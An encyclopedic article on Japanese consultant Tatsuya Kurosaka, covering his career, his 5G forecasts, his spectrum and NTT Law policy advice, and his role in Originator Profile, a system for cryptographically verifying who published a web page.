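# Tatsuya Kurosaka: career and work in Japanese telecoms, internet trust and AI policy

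## Education, consulting career and university posts

Tatsuya Kurosaka (クロサカタツヤ) is a Japanese consultant on information and communications policy. He heads Kuwadate Inc. (株式会社 企), a consultancy he founded in 2008 that advises telecoms and broadcasting companies, and he has held a post at Keio University since 2016. He also advises the Japanese government, mostly the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, 総務省), which is responsible for telecoms, broadcasting and radio spectrum. He wrote a book on 5G mobile networks and co-wrote one on generative AI. He is secretary-general of the group that develops Originator Profile, a technology for checking who published a web page.

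Most of the dates for Kurosaka's career come from short summaries of his working life that he put at the front of two slide decks. *新たな電波政策への期待* (2023) was for a MIC panel on radio spectrum. *私にとっての転機と挑戦* (2025) ("Turning points and challenges for me") was for Internet Week, the yearly conference of the Japan Network Information Center (JPNIC), the association that manages internet addresses in Japan. The two summaries share most of their wording and are both his own account, so neither independently confirms the other.

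The 2025 deck also contains Kurosaka's recollections, which need some care as evidence. JPNIC's theme that year was "challenge × experience × generations", and about a third of registrants were in their twenties, according to JPNIC's *Internet Week 2025 開催報告*. *挑戦×経験×世代* (Ebisawa, 2025) places a closing panel on that theme on the evening of 27 November, the date on Kurosaka's slides. Hiroshi Esaki, a University of Tokyo professor and JPNIC's president, gave his own slides almost the same heading, *私(hiroshi)にとっての転機と挑戦*, so the organisers had probably asked each speaker for turning points. Esaki listed years and employers, while Kurosaka gave anecdotes grouped by the decades of his life, with no closer dates on those slides.

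### Keio and Mitsubishi Research Institute

Kurosaka completed a master's course at Keio's Graduate School of Media and Governance in 1999. He mentioned a Keio master's course in his 2023 summary without naming the school, which he named in his 2025 summary without mentioning the degree. He mentions no first degree in either. He counts 1995 to 2004 as his twenties, which would make him about 24 in 1999. Many people in Japan finish a master's at about that age, so there was probably no long gap before graduate school.

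He then worked at Mitsubishi Research Institute, a company that ministries and businesses pay to run surveys, write technical studies and staff committee offices. Japanese speakers call it a think tank, though English readers may take that term to mean a donor-funded body that publishes its own policy ideas.

Mitsubishi Research Institute's work on IPv6, the addressing system designed to replace the internet's older and nearly exhausted IPv4, is typical. The institute ran the secretariat of Japan's IPv6 Promotion Council, which was founded in October 2000. The council had about 320 companies, organisations and individuals as members by 2003, according to *IPv6普及・高度化推進協議会のご紹介* (Sawabe, 2003), an introduction written on behalf of the secretariat. It held seminars, set up working groups and tested internet access on commuter trains. Years later, the institute surveyed internet providers' adoption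 of IPv6 for a MIC panel. Its *国内外におけるIPv6の動向のご紹介* (2017) reported that 27.6% of ordinary providers and 3.9% of those run by cable television companies had adopted it.

Kurosaka does not give dates or subjects for his time there. He finished at Keio in 1999 and started his company in 2008, so he could have spent at most about nine years there.

The two stories Kurosaka tells about his twenties both involve internet engineers. Late one night in Beijing, over drinks, "Murai-san" told him that he would be chairing an international meeting the next day. This is almost certainly Jun Murai, the Keio professor who helped build the Japanese internet. On another trip, to an IPv6 summit in Madrid, Kurosaka happened to sit near Jawad Khaki, a Microsoft executive in charge of networking software, on the bus from the airport. He worked up the courage to speak to Khaki, who talked to him until they arrived.

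Kurosaka may well have worked on IPv6 for the institute, but Sawabe doesn't mention him, and Kurosaka doesn't mention his employer in either story. His twenties, as he counts them, also began four years before he left Keio, so he could still have been a student when he was in Beijing.

### Kuwadate and the ministry panels

Kurosaka began his thirties (2005 to 2014) by writing a blog. He is now embarrassed by its quality and thinks people read it for the novelty. In 2008 he founded his company, whose name is an ordinary Japanese word for a plan or an undertaking. He told the 2025 audience that he had decided consulting was important work but gave too little help to people trying to make products and services.

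It is hard to tell from outside how far Kuwadate departed from ordinary consulting. Kurosaka describes its business as consulting on management strategy and business development for the telecoms and broadcasting sectors. The OECD's events-page biography, *Tatsuya Kurosaka*, adds research and mentions unnamed "leading companies". No profile names a product that Kuwadate helped to build. Originator Profile, which Kurosaka joined in 2022, is the best candidate for the kind of work he said he wanted, but a separate organisation develops it.

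Kurosaka marked the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 as his next turning point. He noted beside it a sense of mission, an attempt to widen his work, and a resolve to employ people. His resolve to hire suggests that Kuwadate had been very small for its first three years, perhaps just Kurosaka.

By then Kurosaka was already advising government. The earliest post on his 2023 list is membership of Japan's delegation to a working party on data governance and privacy at the OECD, a policy forum of mostly rich countries. He dates it to 2009, a year after he founded the company.

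In Japan, outsiders mostly advise ministries through study groups (検討会 or 懇談会). A ministry picks a subject on which it may want to act, invites people from universities and industry, and usually appoints a senior academic as chair. Companies give presentations, the members question them, and civil servants attend and handle the paperwork. After some months or years, the group publishes a report with recommendations. The ministry then decides how to respond, which can include new rules, subsidies, a bill, or another study group.

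MIC's group on IPv6 shows how a ministry study group works, though Kurosaka was not among the members at the meeting described here. The group held its thirty-sixth meeting on 13 November 2017, for two hours at the ministry, under Tadao Saito of the University of Tokyo and with eight other members, most of them from industry associations. MIC's *IPv6によるインターネット利用高度化に関する研究会第36回会合議事概要* (2017) records presentations by SoftBank, a committee of companies that resell mobile service, and the cable industry's laboratory, followed by comments from the members. Two officials from the ministry's data communications division attended. In 2011, the group had been drafting its third report, *IPv6 によるインターネットの利用高度化に関する研究会 第三次報告書（案）* (2011), which started from the recommendations of the previous one.

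These panels openly include people from industry. MIC's *インターネットの円滑な IPv6 移行に関する調査研究会 構成員* lists the nineteen members of an earlier group on the move to IPv6, along with their employers. Three came from universities and one from an association of consumer advisers, while most of the others worked for companies such as NTT, KDDI, Sony and Hitachi. A consultant's business ties are harder to see than an employee's. Kurosaka sits on telecoms and broadcasting panels while his company sells advice to telecoms and broadcasting companies, and he names no clients, so his profiles don't show how far the two overlap.

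Kurosaka's 2023 list has thirteen entries, most of them government panels. A seat on a study group is decent evidence that officials thought someone worth hearing, and a long run of seats is better evidence. The seats don't show that he changed a policy, because each group reports as a body and the ministry makes the final decision.

The dates in the lists aren't perfectly reliable either. In 2023 Kurosaka listed a panel on telecoms accidents on the same line as one about roaming between networks in emergencies, with 2021 as the starting year. In 2025 he listed the accidents panel separately and dated it to 2022. Combining the two panels may have caused the error. The discrepancy is minor, but it suggests that any single date in these lists may be off by a year or so.

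### University posts

In 2016, Keio made Kurosaka a project associate professor (特任准教授) at the graduate school where he had taken his master's, and he kept his company. Japanese universities use the prefix 特任 for posts outside the regular faculty ladder, often tied to a particular project or source of funding. People from business or government commonly hold these posts alongside another job. In Keio University's staff database, the entry *Kusuda, Shinji* marks the same rank at the same school as "(Non-tenured)", and the entry *鳥谷 真佐子 (トリヤ マサコ)* marks a project professorship as 有期, "fixed-term". These entries are for other people, so they show the kind of post Kurosaka held but not the terms of his own contract.

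In slides for a talk, he lists the appointment among the turning points of his forties (2015 to 2024). He calls it a big thing for him personally to overcome and the moment when "the individual and society connected", but he doesn't explain what he had to overcome. During the pandemic, he writes, his work exploded, he watched society demand digital services, and he saw how many things were not getting done at all. About his move to the United States, he writes only that he had been in an "air pocket" in society and had noticed "unsolved problems" in himself. The talk presumably made these notes clearer.

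The move is probably connected to his post at Georgetown University in Washington, where he has been a visiting researcher (客員研究員) since 2024, though Kurosaka doesn't link the two himself. Of his profiles, only the 2025 summary lists the post, and he names no department or research subject, so this is the least well-supported entry in the chronology.

The evidence for his other appointment of that period is much better, because it comes from the university. Kurosaka is deputy director of Keio's X Dignity Center, which studies what human dignity means as AI develops. The centre was founded out of concern that the "boundary between human and machine is melting away", according to Keio University's *X Dignity Center(SU)*. Its members are mainly lawyers, literary scholars, historians, economists and neuroscientists, so a consultant is unusual among them. X Dignity Center's *MEMBERS* lists NTT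 and the public broadcaster NHK as corporate supporters, which gives the centre ties to both industries that Kuwadate advises.

The same page lists Kurosaka's fields as personal data, artificial intelligence policy, personal information, information privacy and information law. Telecoms is not on the list, although he joined another MIC committee on radio spectrum in 2025. The list shows which part of his experience was useful to a centre on AI and dignity. He was already working on AI before 2024, as a 2021 conference biography, *Tatsuya Kurosaka*, describes him as advising government on "telecommunication policy, Artificial Intelligence and data privacy". Four of the five fields on Keio's list concern personal data or information law, and he had been in the OECD privacy delegation since 2009. Privacy seems to connect his telecoms work to AI policy more directly than anything in his account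 of Kuwadate.

### Job titles and current posts

English-language pages give different academic ranks for Kurosaka. The OECD events page lists him as "Professor" in the heading and "Project Associate Professor" in the biography below it. The biography is right, since Keio gives the lower rank on both of its pages about the centre. The difference matters because "Professor" suggests a full-time academic career, and Kurosaka has run a company throughout.

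The biography in the University of British Columbia's *Tatsuya Kurosaka* matches the OECD one word for word, and the 2021 version differs only in its last lines. Kurosaka or his office most likely wrote the text, and event organisers have copied it since, so finding it on more pages adds little. It is good evidence of how he wants foreign audiences to see him, but of little else.

JPNIC nominated Kurosaka (黒坂達也) as a new director in its *役員候補者プロフィール* (2024). The members elected him that June, and he took on "social issues" as his area. In his statement of aims for JPNIC's *2023年度事業報告・収支決算*, he promised to explain afresh the internet's value as a model of decision-making by many different parties, and to help it become a space with more trust.

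In May 2026 the association nominated him for another term, and JPNIC's *役員候補者プロフィール* (2026) still lists him as head of Kuwadate. His return was likely, because the slate had twenty names and members had elected twenty directors two years earlier. The English list in JPNIC's *Board of Trustees* also includes him, but it doesn't confirm the result. It must describe the board from before the vote, because it includes a director who was not on the 2026 slate and omits the slate's only newcomer.

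His university posts are harder to confirm for 2026. The X Dignity Center's member list is undated, and Keio University gives 30 June 2026 as the end of the centre's operating period. Keio may have renewed it, as universities often do with such centres. The latest evidence of his Georgetown post is his own slide from November 2025.

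## Telecoms and 5G: his book and policy advice

Kurosaka's book *5Gでビジネスはどう変わるのか* ("How will 5G change business?") came out in November 2019, four months before 5G service began in Japan. He argued that the dream technology the press was describing would arrive late and in stages, and that companies should plan for each stage. His 2025 profile lists no other telecoms book and no regular column. He called the book co-written in a 2020 profile, but the National Diet Library's catalogue and his 2025 profile name him as the sole author.

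### How 5G differs from 4G

5G is the fifth generation of mobile network technology. The international standards group 3GPP produces a new generation roughly every ten years. 5G's designers promised higher speeds, shorter delays and many more devices on each base station.

In *5Gへの正しい期待の仕方* (2021) ("The right way to have expectations of 5G"), the published report of a lecture, Kurosaka explained why 5G is fast but hard to provide everywhere. Operators received wide bands of frequencies for 5G, which allow higher speeds much as extra lanes let a road carry more traffic. But those bands are at high frequencies, where radio waves behave more like light, so buildings, trees and rain obstruct them. Even some insulating window glass weakens them badly. An operator therefore needs a great many small base stations, perhaps one in every room, whereas 4G could rely on tall masts.

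Verizon's early home 5G service in Sacramento shows how this affects the economics. In *MVNOにとっての5Gと2020年* (2020), a talk for companies that resell mobile service over other operators' networks, Kurosaka said Verizon had put up 107 small base stations, which could reach 2,861 homes, or about 27 each. An estimated 1.5 homes per station had subscribed.

Operators could also launch 5G by attaching new radios to their existing 4G core, the central part of the network that directs traffic. That makes phone connections faster but adds little else. A full 5G core lets an operator offer "slices", separate virtual networks that each have their own speed or reliability.

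### The book's forecast

Kurosaka divided the spread of 5G into four stages, "dawn and peak", "disillusionment", "enlightenment" and "stability", according to the publisher's summary in Japan Book Bank's *How 5G Changes Business* (2019). The stages closely follow the "hype cycle" of the research firm Gartner, in which expectations of a new technology soar, collapse and recover as people find real uses for it. In one of the book's four chapters, Kurosaka uses this timeline to work out when a company should develop a business. In another, he picks promising ventures industry by industry.

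In his 2020 talk, Kurosaka presented a 5G roadmap that he labelled a hypothesis and that is probably close to the one in his book. He put 5G radios on 4G cores in 2020, full 5G cores in "2022?" and upgrades to those cores in "2026?". He expected a world "not much different from 4G" at first, with video and games coming early and smart factories, smart cities and self-driving cars later.

He also expected different companies to take the lead. *5G イノベーションとこれからの規制緩和*, a white paper he wrote with Shoji and Koguchi after 5G went on sale, argued that any service company or town might become a telecoms operator. Operators had built the 4G network and everyone else had designed services to fit it, but with 5G each company could ask for what it needed, such as short delays or high speed, and build the connection into its own product. The three writers expected much of the demand to come from bus companies,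 retailers and local governments, which already knew their customers but had never thought of themselves as being in telecoms.

The weak point in Kurosaka's argument is the step from wanting data to needing 5G. One of his main examples was Amazon Go, a shop without checkout queues. He had visited one and counted five to ten cameras on a single refrigerator, and he said that such shops sold 1.5 times as much as supermarkets of the same size. But he admitted that Amazon Go didn't use 5G. The example is decent evidence that a shop can profit from watching its customers closely, but it doesn't show that the shop needs 5G to do so.

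The pessimistic half of the forecast proved largely accurate. In May 2021 Kurosaka said that none of the uses people had imagined around 2016 was in commercial service. He compared the 5G signal to a rare Pokémon, which vanishes when a crowd gathers. In *MWC23に見る5Gビジネスと我が国における現状の考察* (2023), slides on a mobile industry trade show, he described a "4G wall", meaning that Japanese 4G was so good and relatively cheap that customers had little reason to want more. Fibre was also so widespread that home internet over 5G, an early use in the United States, had less to offer in Japan.

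The optimistic half of his forecast is harder to judge. Kurosaka and his co-authors had written that 5G could begin to spread in earnest in about three years, or around 2023. In spring 2023 he still thought home internet was about the only viable business for the highest 5G frequencies on their own. His evidence stops there, so it doesn't show whether Japanese factories and cities took up 5G in 2025 and 2026 as he expected in his roadmap.

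### The 2023 spectrum presentation

Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments decide who may use which part of the radio spectrum. On 15 November 2023 MIC opened a study group on how spectrum policy could help digital business, and Kurosaka was one of two members who gave presentations. MIC's summary of the meeting doesn't include what he said, so the remaining source is his slides, which are terse.

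Kurosaka began with a "chicken and egg" problem. He didn't explain it, but the phrase usually means that operators won't build a network until there are paying uses for it, and companies won't develop those uses until the network exists. He thought consumer 5G was only "a matter of time". To encourage progress, he suggested more support for compatible devices, simpler licences and frequency auctions with conditions attached.

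Kurosaka then argued that the industry had become more complicated. Up to 4G, an operator bought equipment, ran the network and sold service to people and companies. With 5G, cloud companies may run parts of the network, other firms may own masts that several operators share, and a business may buy capacity to include in its own products or services. Kurosaka still treated operators as central but wanted policy to take account of these other companies. He also expected more computing to take place near the user instead of in a distant data centre, partly because of AI.

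From this he drew several proposals:

- MIC should reassign frequencies more boldly, with the society and industry of 2040 to 2050 in mind.
- Its requirements should move from "nationwide" to "spot-wise", meaning that they would apply to particular places.
- Users should share frequencies and capacity more dynamically, as demand changes.
- Policy should also protect reliability and security, and use the fees that spectrum users pay to help revive the telecoms industry.

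Kurosaka mentioned factories and cars as sources of traffic in places with "things but no people". A parts plant, for example, might have two hundred robots, a small night shift and no homes nearby. If MIC judges operators by the share of the population they cover, a base station there adds almost nothing to an operator's score, so the operator will probably build in a suburb first. A spot-wise rule could require a certain speed and delay inside the plant. Cameras on the line could send pictures to an on-site computer, which would stop a faulty machine without waiting for a reply from Tokyo. The plant could borrow frequencies unused nearby at night and return them in the morning. The connection would have to be more reliable than a phone's, since losing it could halt production.

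Companies in Japan can already build private "local 5G" networks on their own premises, as Kurosaka pointed out in 2021. Spot-wise rules would therefore matter most to companies that don't want to run a network, and to things that move between sites, such as cars. Kurosaka didn't explain on the slides how MIC would choose the spots or who would pay.

Other members' comments suggest two difficulties. Mika Nakajima, a lawyer, said the group needed to consider how to guarantee broadband in disadvantaged areas. A spot-wise rule could make that harder, because some places have neither many people nor many machines. Yosuke Yasuda, an economist, cited an international ranking that put Japan second of 63 countries for wireless broadband subscriptions and last for companies' agility and use of big data. If the main obstacle is that Japanese companies don't know how to use the data, better access to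 spectrum will help less than Kurosaka hoped.

Speakers at the meeting did support his account of why 5G had disappointed. A MIC official said operators had often reused 4G frequencies for 5G and been slow to build networks in the higher bands. Hiroyuki Morikawa, the chair, added that Japan's 4G had perhaps been too good.

Kurosaka gave another presentation to a MIC technology committee in February 2024, on the future of mobile networks. He was still on the spectrum panel that August, when it considered its draft report after a public consultation, according to MIC's *デジタルビジネス拡大に向けた電波政策懇談会（第10回）議事要旨* (2024).

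### The NTT Law

NTT was Japan's state telephone monopoly until 1985, when the government turned it into a company. The NTT Law applies to its holding company and its two regional companies, NTT East and NTT West. Hayashi, a law professor at Nagoya University, explained in slides prepared for MIC, *市場環境の変化に対応したNTT法の在り方*, that the law started from NTT's duties, which included providing telephone service everywhere and carrying out research. Controls such as the state's shareholding and limits on foreign directors were meant to ensure that NTT fulfilled these duties. The law also restricted the regional companies' business to protect competition.

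Ishioka (2023), in *NTT再編の論理とNTT法*, traced the recent dispute to a ruling-party committee looking for ways to pay for defence. In June 2023 the committee raised the possibility of selling the state's NTT shares. The Japan Times (2023) reported that by December a party panel wanted to scrap the NTT Law by 2025 so that NTT could operate more freely and compete abroad.

There is little evidence of Kurosaka's own position. BTW Media, a trade news site, reported that he was pushing for significant reform of the law. It said he thought rules written for infrastructure inherited from the state should change with technology and shouldn't stifle innovation at NTT, but that fair competition and consumer protection still mattered. The article doesn't quote him or make clear whether he wanted to amend the law or abolish it, which was the main point of the dispute.

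NTT's rivals fought abolition of the NTT Law. KDDI's *181 Entities Announce Joint Position on NTT Law Revisions* (2023) set out the opposition of 181 organisations, including telecoms operators and local governments. Toshiaki Tateishi, vice-chairman of an association of internet providers, made a fuller case in November 2024. He argued that rural areas could lose their provider of last resort and that small local firms could not match NTT's brand. He also argued that a foreign takeover was a security risk because NTT had inherited poles, ducts and other national infrastructure.

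The law survived, with large changes. An amendment in 2024 ended the research duties and replaced a complete ban on foreign directors with a limit of under a third of the board. In January 2025 MIC decided to keep many of the remaining provisions, including the state's shareholding, according to Jiji Press' *NTT法の廃止見送り 総務省、改正案提出へ* (2025). Another amending Act that year limited the duty to provide telephone service everywhere, so that it covers only places that no other company serves, and extended it to broadband. NTT East and West must take on this duty wherever no other company has been designated to do so. They gained more freedom over their choice of business, but now need approval to sell poles and ducts, which addresses part of Tateishi's objection. These changes fit the reform that BTW Media attributed to Kurosaka, though there's no evidence that he influenced them.

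### Consumer protection and network outages

Since 2016 Kurosaka has attended a regular MIC meeting that monitors how consumer-protection rules for telecoms work in practice. In 2021 he joined a panel on what those rules should be. His profiles give only the names of these panels and the dates he joined, so they don't show what his views were.

Kurosaka gave some of his policy advice in answers to questions after the 2021 lecture. A listener asked how companies could assure people that a suggestion based on their data wasn't an attempt to steer them. He started from the usual conditions that a "nudge", a design that encourages one choice without forcing it, should serve the public interest and be transparent. As predictions come closer to the individual, he said, people need more say in them and proper remedies when they go wrong. He thought this called for industry-wide rules as well as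 good conduct by single companies.

In the lecture he had said that he began joining panels on data at about the time he started his company, and that 5G was finally bringing the two subjects together. Sensors in a shop or a street would collect information about people who weren't looking at a phone. The questions he was asking as a telecoms consultant, about prediction, error and redress, apply equally to AI.

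His work on outages is more technical. Operators must report serious network failures to MIC. In the early 2020s, Kurosaka joined a panel of outside experts that normally meets every month to examine these reports and look for causes. Since 2024 he has also belonged to a working group on emergency roaming, which would let customers of a failed network connect through a rival's.

### Consultant and government adviser

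MIC uses outsiders on its outage panel because failures have become larger, longer and more complicated and it wants specialists to examine them, according to the panel's rules, last revised in March 2026. The ten members are seven academics, a business journalist, an official of the national consumer centre and Kurosaka, listed as head of Kuwadate. A consultant can know things the others may not, such as how an operator decides what to spend on backup equipment.

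The same knowledge also raises a concern about conflicts of interest. Kuwadate advises telecoms and broadcasting companies, and its 2019 company profile also lists advertising and government projects. Someone in Kurosaka's position could favour a client's interests without meaning to, or learn a competitor's secrets while serving on a panel.

The outage panel's rules address both risks. A member with an interest in a matter must tell the secretariat and stay away from the meeting about it. Members must keep confidential information secret, even after they leave the panel, and may not act on it. There is no sign that Kurosaka has broken these rules. But members declare their interests to officials, and the meetings are normally closed, so the public can't easily see how often members step aside.

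A rule of this kind also suits outages better than broad policy. An outage usually involves one operator, and a member who advises it can miss a meeting, but spectrum policy affects every operator at once. Kurosaka's proposal to spend spectrum fees on reviving the telecoms industry could benefit many of the companies that a firm like his might advise. So could looser telecoms rules, which the white paper supported and said would help most operators. Both ideas may be good. Kurosaka told the spectrum panel on his opening slide that he consults for the industry, so its members could take that into account, though the slide named no clients.

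## Checking who published what online: Originator Profile

According to the dates Kurosaka gives, he joined Japan's OECD privacy delegation more than a decade before he began working on Originator Profile (OP). The 2021 conference biography mentions the delegation but gives no starting year. He has also sat on an OECD expert committee on "data free flow with trust" since 2024, according to his 2025 profile. This is the Japanese government's phrase for the idea that data should cross borders freely as long as countries protect privacy and security.

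He also worked on Trusted Web, an initiative the Japanese government began in 2020 to make data and identities on the internet easier to verify. The Web of Trust Map, an online directory of people and projects, lists him as a member of Trusted Web's Promotion Council and chair of the council's task force. The entry has no dates, and he left the post off his 2025 list.

People can claim to be almost anyone on the web. One remedy is a record that a trusted body has signed electronically. A university could sign a record of a degree, for example, and an employer could check the signature without ringing the university. OP uses much the same method to identify publishers.

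### Kurosaka's part in OP CIP

Kurosaka didn't invent OP. The idea came from a 2021 project at Dentsu, an advertising group struggling with malicious online ads, according to PPC Land's *Yomiuri and Asahi gain cryptographic IDs* (2026), a trade-press article based largely on reporting by the journalism site Nieman Lab. Dentsu worked out the specification with Jun Murai of Keio, and news publishers joined later.

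The Originator Profile Collaborative Innovation Partnership (OP CIP), which develops the technology, was established on 15 December 2022. Murai was its chairman, and eight of its eleven members were newspaper, broadcasting or other media companies, according to The Japan Times' *Announcement Originator Profile Collaborative Innovation Partnership established* (2023). By May 2026 it had 48 members.

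Kurosaka has been secretary-general since 2022. His profiles don't describe his duties, and another Keio researcher, Shigeya Suzuki, leads the technical work. In public, Kurosaka has mostly explained OP to officials, reporters and foreign readers. His contribution is therefore much easier to see in the arguments about how people should use OP than in its design.

### How OP works

1. A newspaper applies for a profile. It gives its web domain and proof that it exists, such as its company registration.
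2. A third party, such as an industry association, checks these details and signs a record of them. This record is the newspaper's Originator Profile, and its identifier links the newspaper's pages to it. The record can also include membership of industry associations and the newspaper's editorial policy.
3. The newspaper signs each article. Its software combines the text with a secret number, the private key, to produce a digital signature. Only someone with the private key can produce that signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
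4. The reader's browser checks both signatures. The first shows that the third party vouches for the newspaper, and the second shows that nobody has changed the article since the newspaper signed it.

In early 2026, the second step still relied on a stand-in certifier. In *「Originator Profile」の開発と社会実装* (2026), a report to MIC on its latest trial, OP CIP explained that it had certified the participants itself, under invented names such as "Fictional Verification Bureau" (架空検証局). Several media and advertising associations had informally agreed to take over the checks but had not yet settled the procedures. The trial therefore tested the software, but not how well an independent certifier would carry out the checks.

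### Three cases

Suppose a newspaper reports after an earthquake that a town's tap water is safe, and signs the article.

In a Japan Times supplement in May 2024, Kurosaka wrote that readers would still be able to identify an article's originator when it appeared away from its publisher's own site. The browser tool shows the site's operator and the article's author separately, so a reader of a news aggregator could see both. This is harder in practice because news agencies and aggregators all have different systems, and OP CIP was still adapting its design to them in 2026. If a site copies an article's text without its signature, the browser has nothing to check.

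If someone changes "safe" to "unsafe" in the copy, the old signature no longer matches the text and the check fails. But a forger can remove the signature, leaving an unsigned page with the newspaper's logo on it. The reader then has to notice that the signature is missing.

The Japan Fact-check Center's *経済学者・成田悠輔氏「逮捕」は偽ニュース* (2026) describes one such page, a fake article about the supposed arrest of the economist Yusuke Narita. It copied the logo and menus of the business newspaper Nikkei, sat on an unrelated domain, and spread through paid posts on X. With OP, readers could have seen that the page had no Nikkei profile, but only if they knew to expect one. Nikkei takes part in OP CIP, but the partnership did not list it among the sites using OP that March.

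In the third case, the newspaper itself gets the story wrong, or publishes an AI-written article with an invented quotation from the mayor. It signs the article as usual and every check succeeds, because the text came from the newspaper and nobody has altered it. OP verifies an article's origin, so readers still have to judge whether it is true. The signature still helps, because readers know whom to complain to and the newspaper can't easily deny publishing the piece. A thief with the newspaper's private key could also sign false articles in its name. OP's engineers discussed key theft as one of their main technical problems, according to *Originator Profile Overview and further discussions* (2025), a transcript from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web.

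Kurosaka has sometimes described OP as doing more than this. In the 2024 supplement he compared it to "a label that clarifies the manufacturer and ingredients" and expected it to help people identify publishers of high-quality articles. OP does identify the publisher, as a label identifies a manufacturer, but the signature doesn't reveal an article's ingredients, such as its sources or whether a reporter used AI. Readers can judge quality from a verified name only if they already know something about the publisher.

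### OP and C2PA

A better-known standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a photograph, video or sound file. OP instead identifies the organisation behind a web page and doesn't authenticate individual photographs or clips. C2PA could show that someone cropped a picture of earthquake damage, while OP could show that the Asahi Shimbun published the page it appears on. A newspaper could use both, and the two groups have discussed working together.

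### Kurosaka's statement on online information

Kurosaka set out the politics of OP in an undated written statement, probably submitted in November 2023, to a MIC study group on keeping the flow of online information healthy. In it he introduces himself and mentions a closed trial on the open internet that had just started. MIC had compiled the members' main opinions by 21 November, and the minutes of the fourth meeting, on 15 December, list him as a member present.

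In the statement, Kurosaka argued that OP's developers must keep a neutral technology that anyone can use for many purposes strictly separate from the governance of speech. Otherwise, he wrote, the technology would be at strong risk of becoming a tool for regulating speech and of obstructing free and fair business. He credited the point to Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar who argued that software design can control what people do, much as laws can.

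Kurosaka's solution was to leave the rules to industry bodies. An association would apply its own standards to its members and use OP to let readers verify information from them. He called this self-regulation or loose co-regulation, in which an industry sets and applies its own rules within a framework backed by government. For example, a newspaper association might require its members to publish corrections promptly and certify those that agreed. The government could require the association to have a fair appeals process without judging articles itself.

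He took the same position on deepfakes, which are recordings made or altered with AI to show people doing or saying things they never did. He thought false information spread with deepfakes could threaten democracy as well as public safety. But he wanted the response to be as democratic as possible and lawmakers to establish the facts that justified any new law. He described disinformation as a set of interconnected problems whose symptoms and causes both needed to be treated.

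Kurosaka also reported a suggestion that OP might help with AI training data and AI output, and said that OP's developers were taking it into account. He didn't explain how it would help. An AI developer could presumably use signatures to check which publisher a training text came from and whether anyone had changed it. A company could also sign its chatbot's answers to show that it vouched for them. Neither use would help readers tell whether AI had written an unsigned text.

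The separation he wanted is hardest to maintain in certification, because someone must decide which associations may certify publishers. For now OP CIP decides, and the newspapers in its advertising trial first had to accept its charter. In a talk recorded in W3C's minutes *CCG Asia-Pacific 2026-05-21* (2026), the engineers said they eventually want to spread the job among several independent bodies. That would help, but the cryptography would not prevent a future government from making a certificate compulsory. Kurosaka partly conceded this when he wrote that technology already contains ideas about how to govern. Protection against censorship would have to come from law and the certifiers' independence.

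### Established media and unsigned speech

Freelance reporters and two-person news sites may not have the obvious route to certification that a large newspaper in a publishers' association has. OP CIP is also considering charging publishers to use the system, which would matter more to smaller publishers.

In *Everyone will try to credential news creators in 2027. Nobody should*, Nelson (2026) argues against letting a government, party or platform decide who is a credible source. She writes that critics often dismiss online news creators for commenting on other people's reporting, though newspaper columnists do the same and people call that journalism. She writes about the United States and doesn't discuss OP. Her argument applies to OP only if a certificate of identity comes to serve as a certificate of credibility.

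"We don't want a whitelist for good media," OP CIP's deputy secretary-general, Makoto Yoshiike, told Nieman Lab. That fairly describes the software, but OP CIP said in its report to MIC that it hoped search engines and social networks would use OP in their algorithms, so that users would see senders whose authenticity had been confirmed. It also hoped that advertisers would use OP to avoid funding sites that rely on sensational content. An honest site without a profile could then lose readers and income, even if nobody had drawn up a whitelist.

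The other worry is that readers will distrust anything unsigned. The Yomiuri Shimbun, a founding member of OP CIP, presented this as a benefit, writing that OP makes it "easier for consumers to view non-OP content with skepticism". Kurosaka made a related argument in 2024, that most publishers of disinformation want to hide their identities, but this is also true of many whistleblowers.

OP exposes a fake Nikkei page only if readers treat a missing profile as a warning, and readers who do that will also be warier of an honest blog without one. Hardly any pages carry OP now, so a missing profile means almost nothing. If most large publishers adopt it, OP will become more useful for spotting impostors, but it will also make readers more suspicious of anyone who has no certificate.

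There is little evidence yet on how readers would react to an OP badge. 久遠 (2026), in *ニュース動画に出典表示を加えると視聴者の信頼度が向上*, reports an American study by Proof News and the Paris university Sciences Po, in which 2,000 adults saw labels about sources and reporting standards with news videos and 1,600 saw them with articles. The labels significantly raised trust in the videos but had limited effects on the articles, and some backfired on articles about contentious subjects. The comparison is loose because those labels described how journalists had worked, whereas an OP badge mainly identifies the publisher. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that a badge beside a newspaper article will raise trust much. OP CIP plans to study users' reactions once it has a public version.

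### From the 2023 trial to 2026

OP was still being tested in 2023, when a Yomiuri executive presented it at a news industry congress in Taipei. WAN-IFRA's *Originator Profile cross industry project aims for safer cyberspace* (2023) reported that 28 media companies were involved. Kurosaka later wrote that the 2023 trial had successfully verified articles from newspapers and broadcasters, but he gave no figures.

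Prime Minister Fumio Kishida soon supported the project. In an interview that October, he said he wanted to raise OP in the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan was leading as G7 chair to develop international rules for generative AI. He called OP "worth being taken up as a subject for cooperation", according to The Japan News' *PM Kishida keen to discuss use of Originator Profile technology* (2023). The interview doesn't show whether the other G7 countries shared his interest.

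The Yomiuri conducted that interview, and The Japan News is its English-language paper. OP CIP's head office is at the same Tokyo address as the Yomiuri's, and Yoshiike works for both. The Japan Times, which ran Kurosaka's 2024 article, is a founding member too. In December 2025 The Japan News covered a symposium that OP CIP had held with Keio's X Dignity Center, as the centre noted in *[Media Coverage] The Japan News featured the joint symposium*. Kurosaka holds senior posts at both organisations that held it. Because of these ties, the articles are weak evidence that OP works, though they are reliable enough for what OP's supporters said and when.

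In his May 2024 article, Kurosaka wrote that OP had moved from experiment to implementation. He said that some publishers planned to use it in their regular work by the end of that year, and that some internet users would be able to see it as early as the summer. Eventually, he wrote, every browser would let readers check a page with one click, without installing anything. He also proposed a showcase on the Noto Peninsula, where an earthquake on 1 January 2024 had led to a large amount of false information. Local governments, media and telecoms firms there would use OP to mark their information as authentic.

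Progress has been slower than that. In March 2026 OP CIP listed 17 sites. On eight of them, readers with the right tool could confirm only that someone had checked the site's operator. The other nine, including the Asahi, the Yomiuri and the prefectures of Tottori and Aichi, were also signing their content or preparing to. The Hokkoku Shimbun, a newspaper from the prefecture that includes Noto, was among the nine, but no local government from the area was on the list. OP CIP had made an add-on for WordPress, the most widely used web publishing software, but then found that few Japanese media companies and local governments use it.

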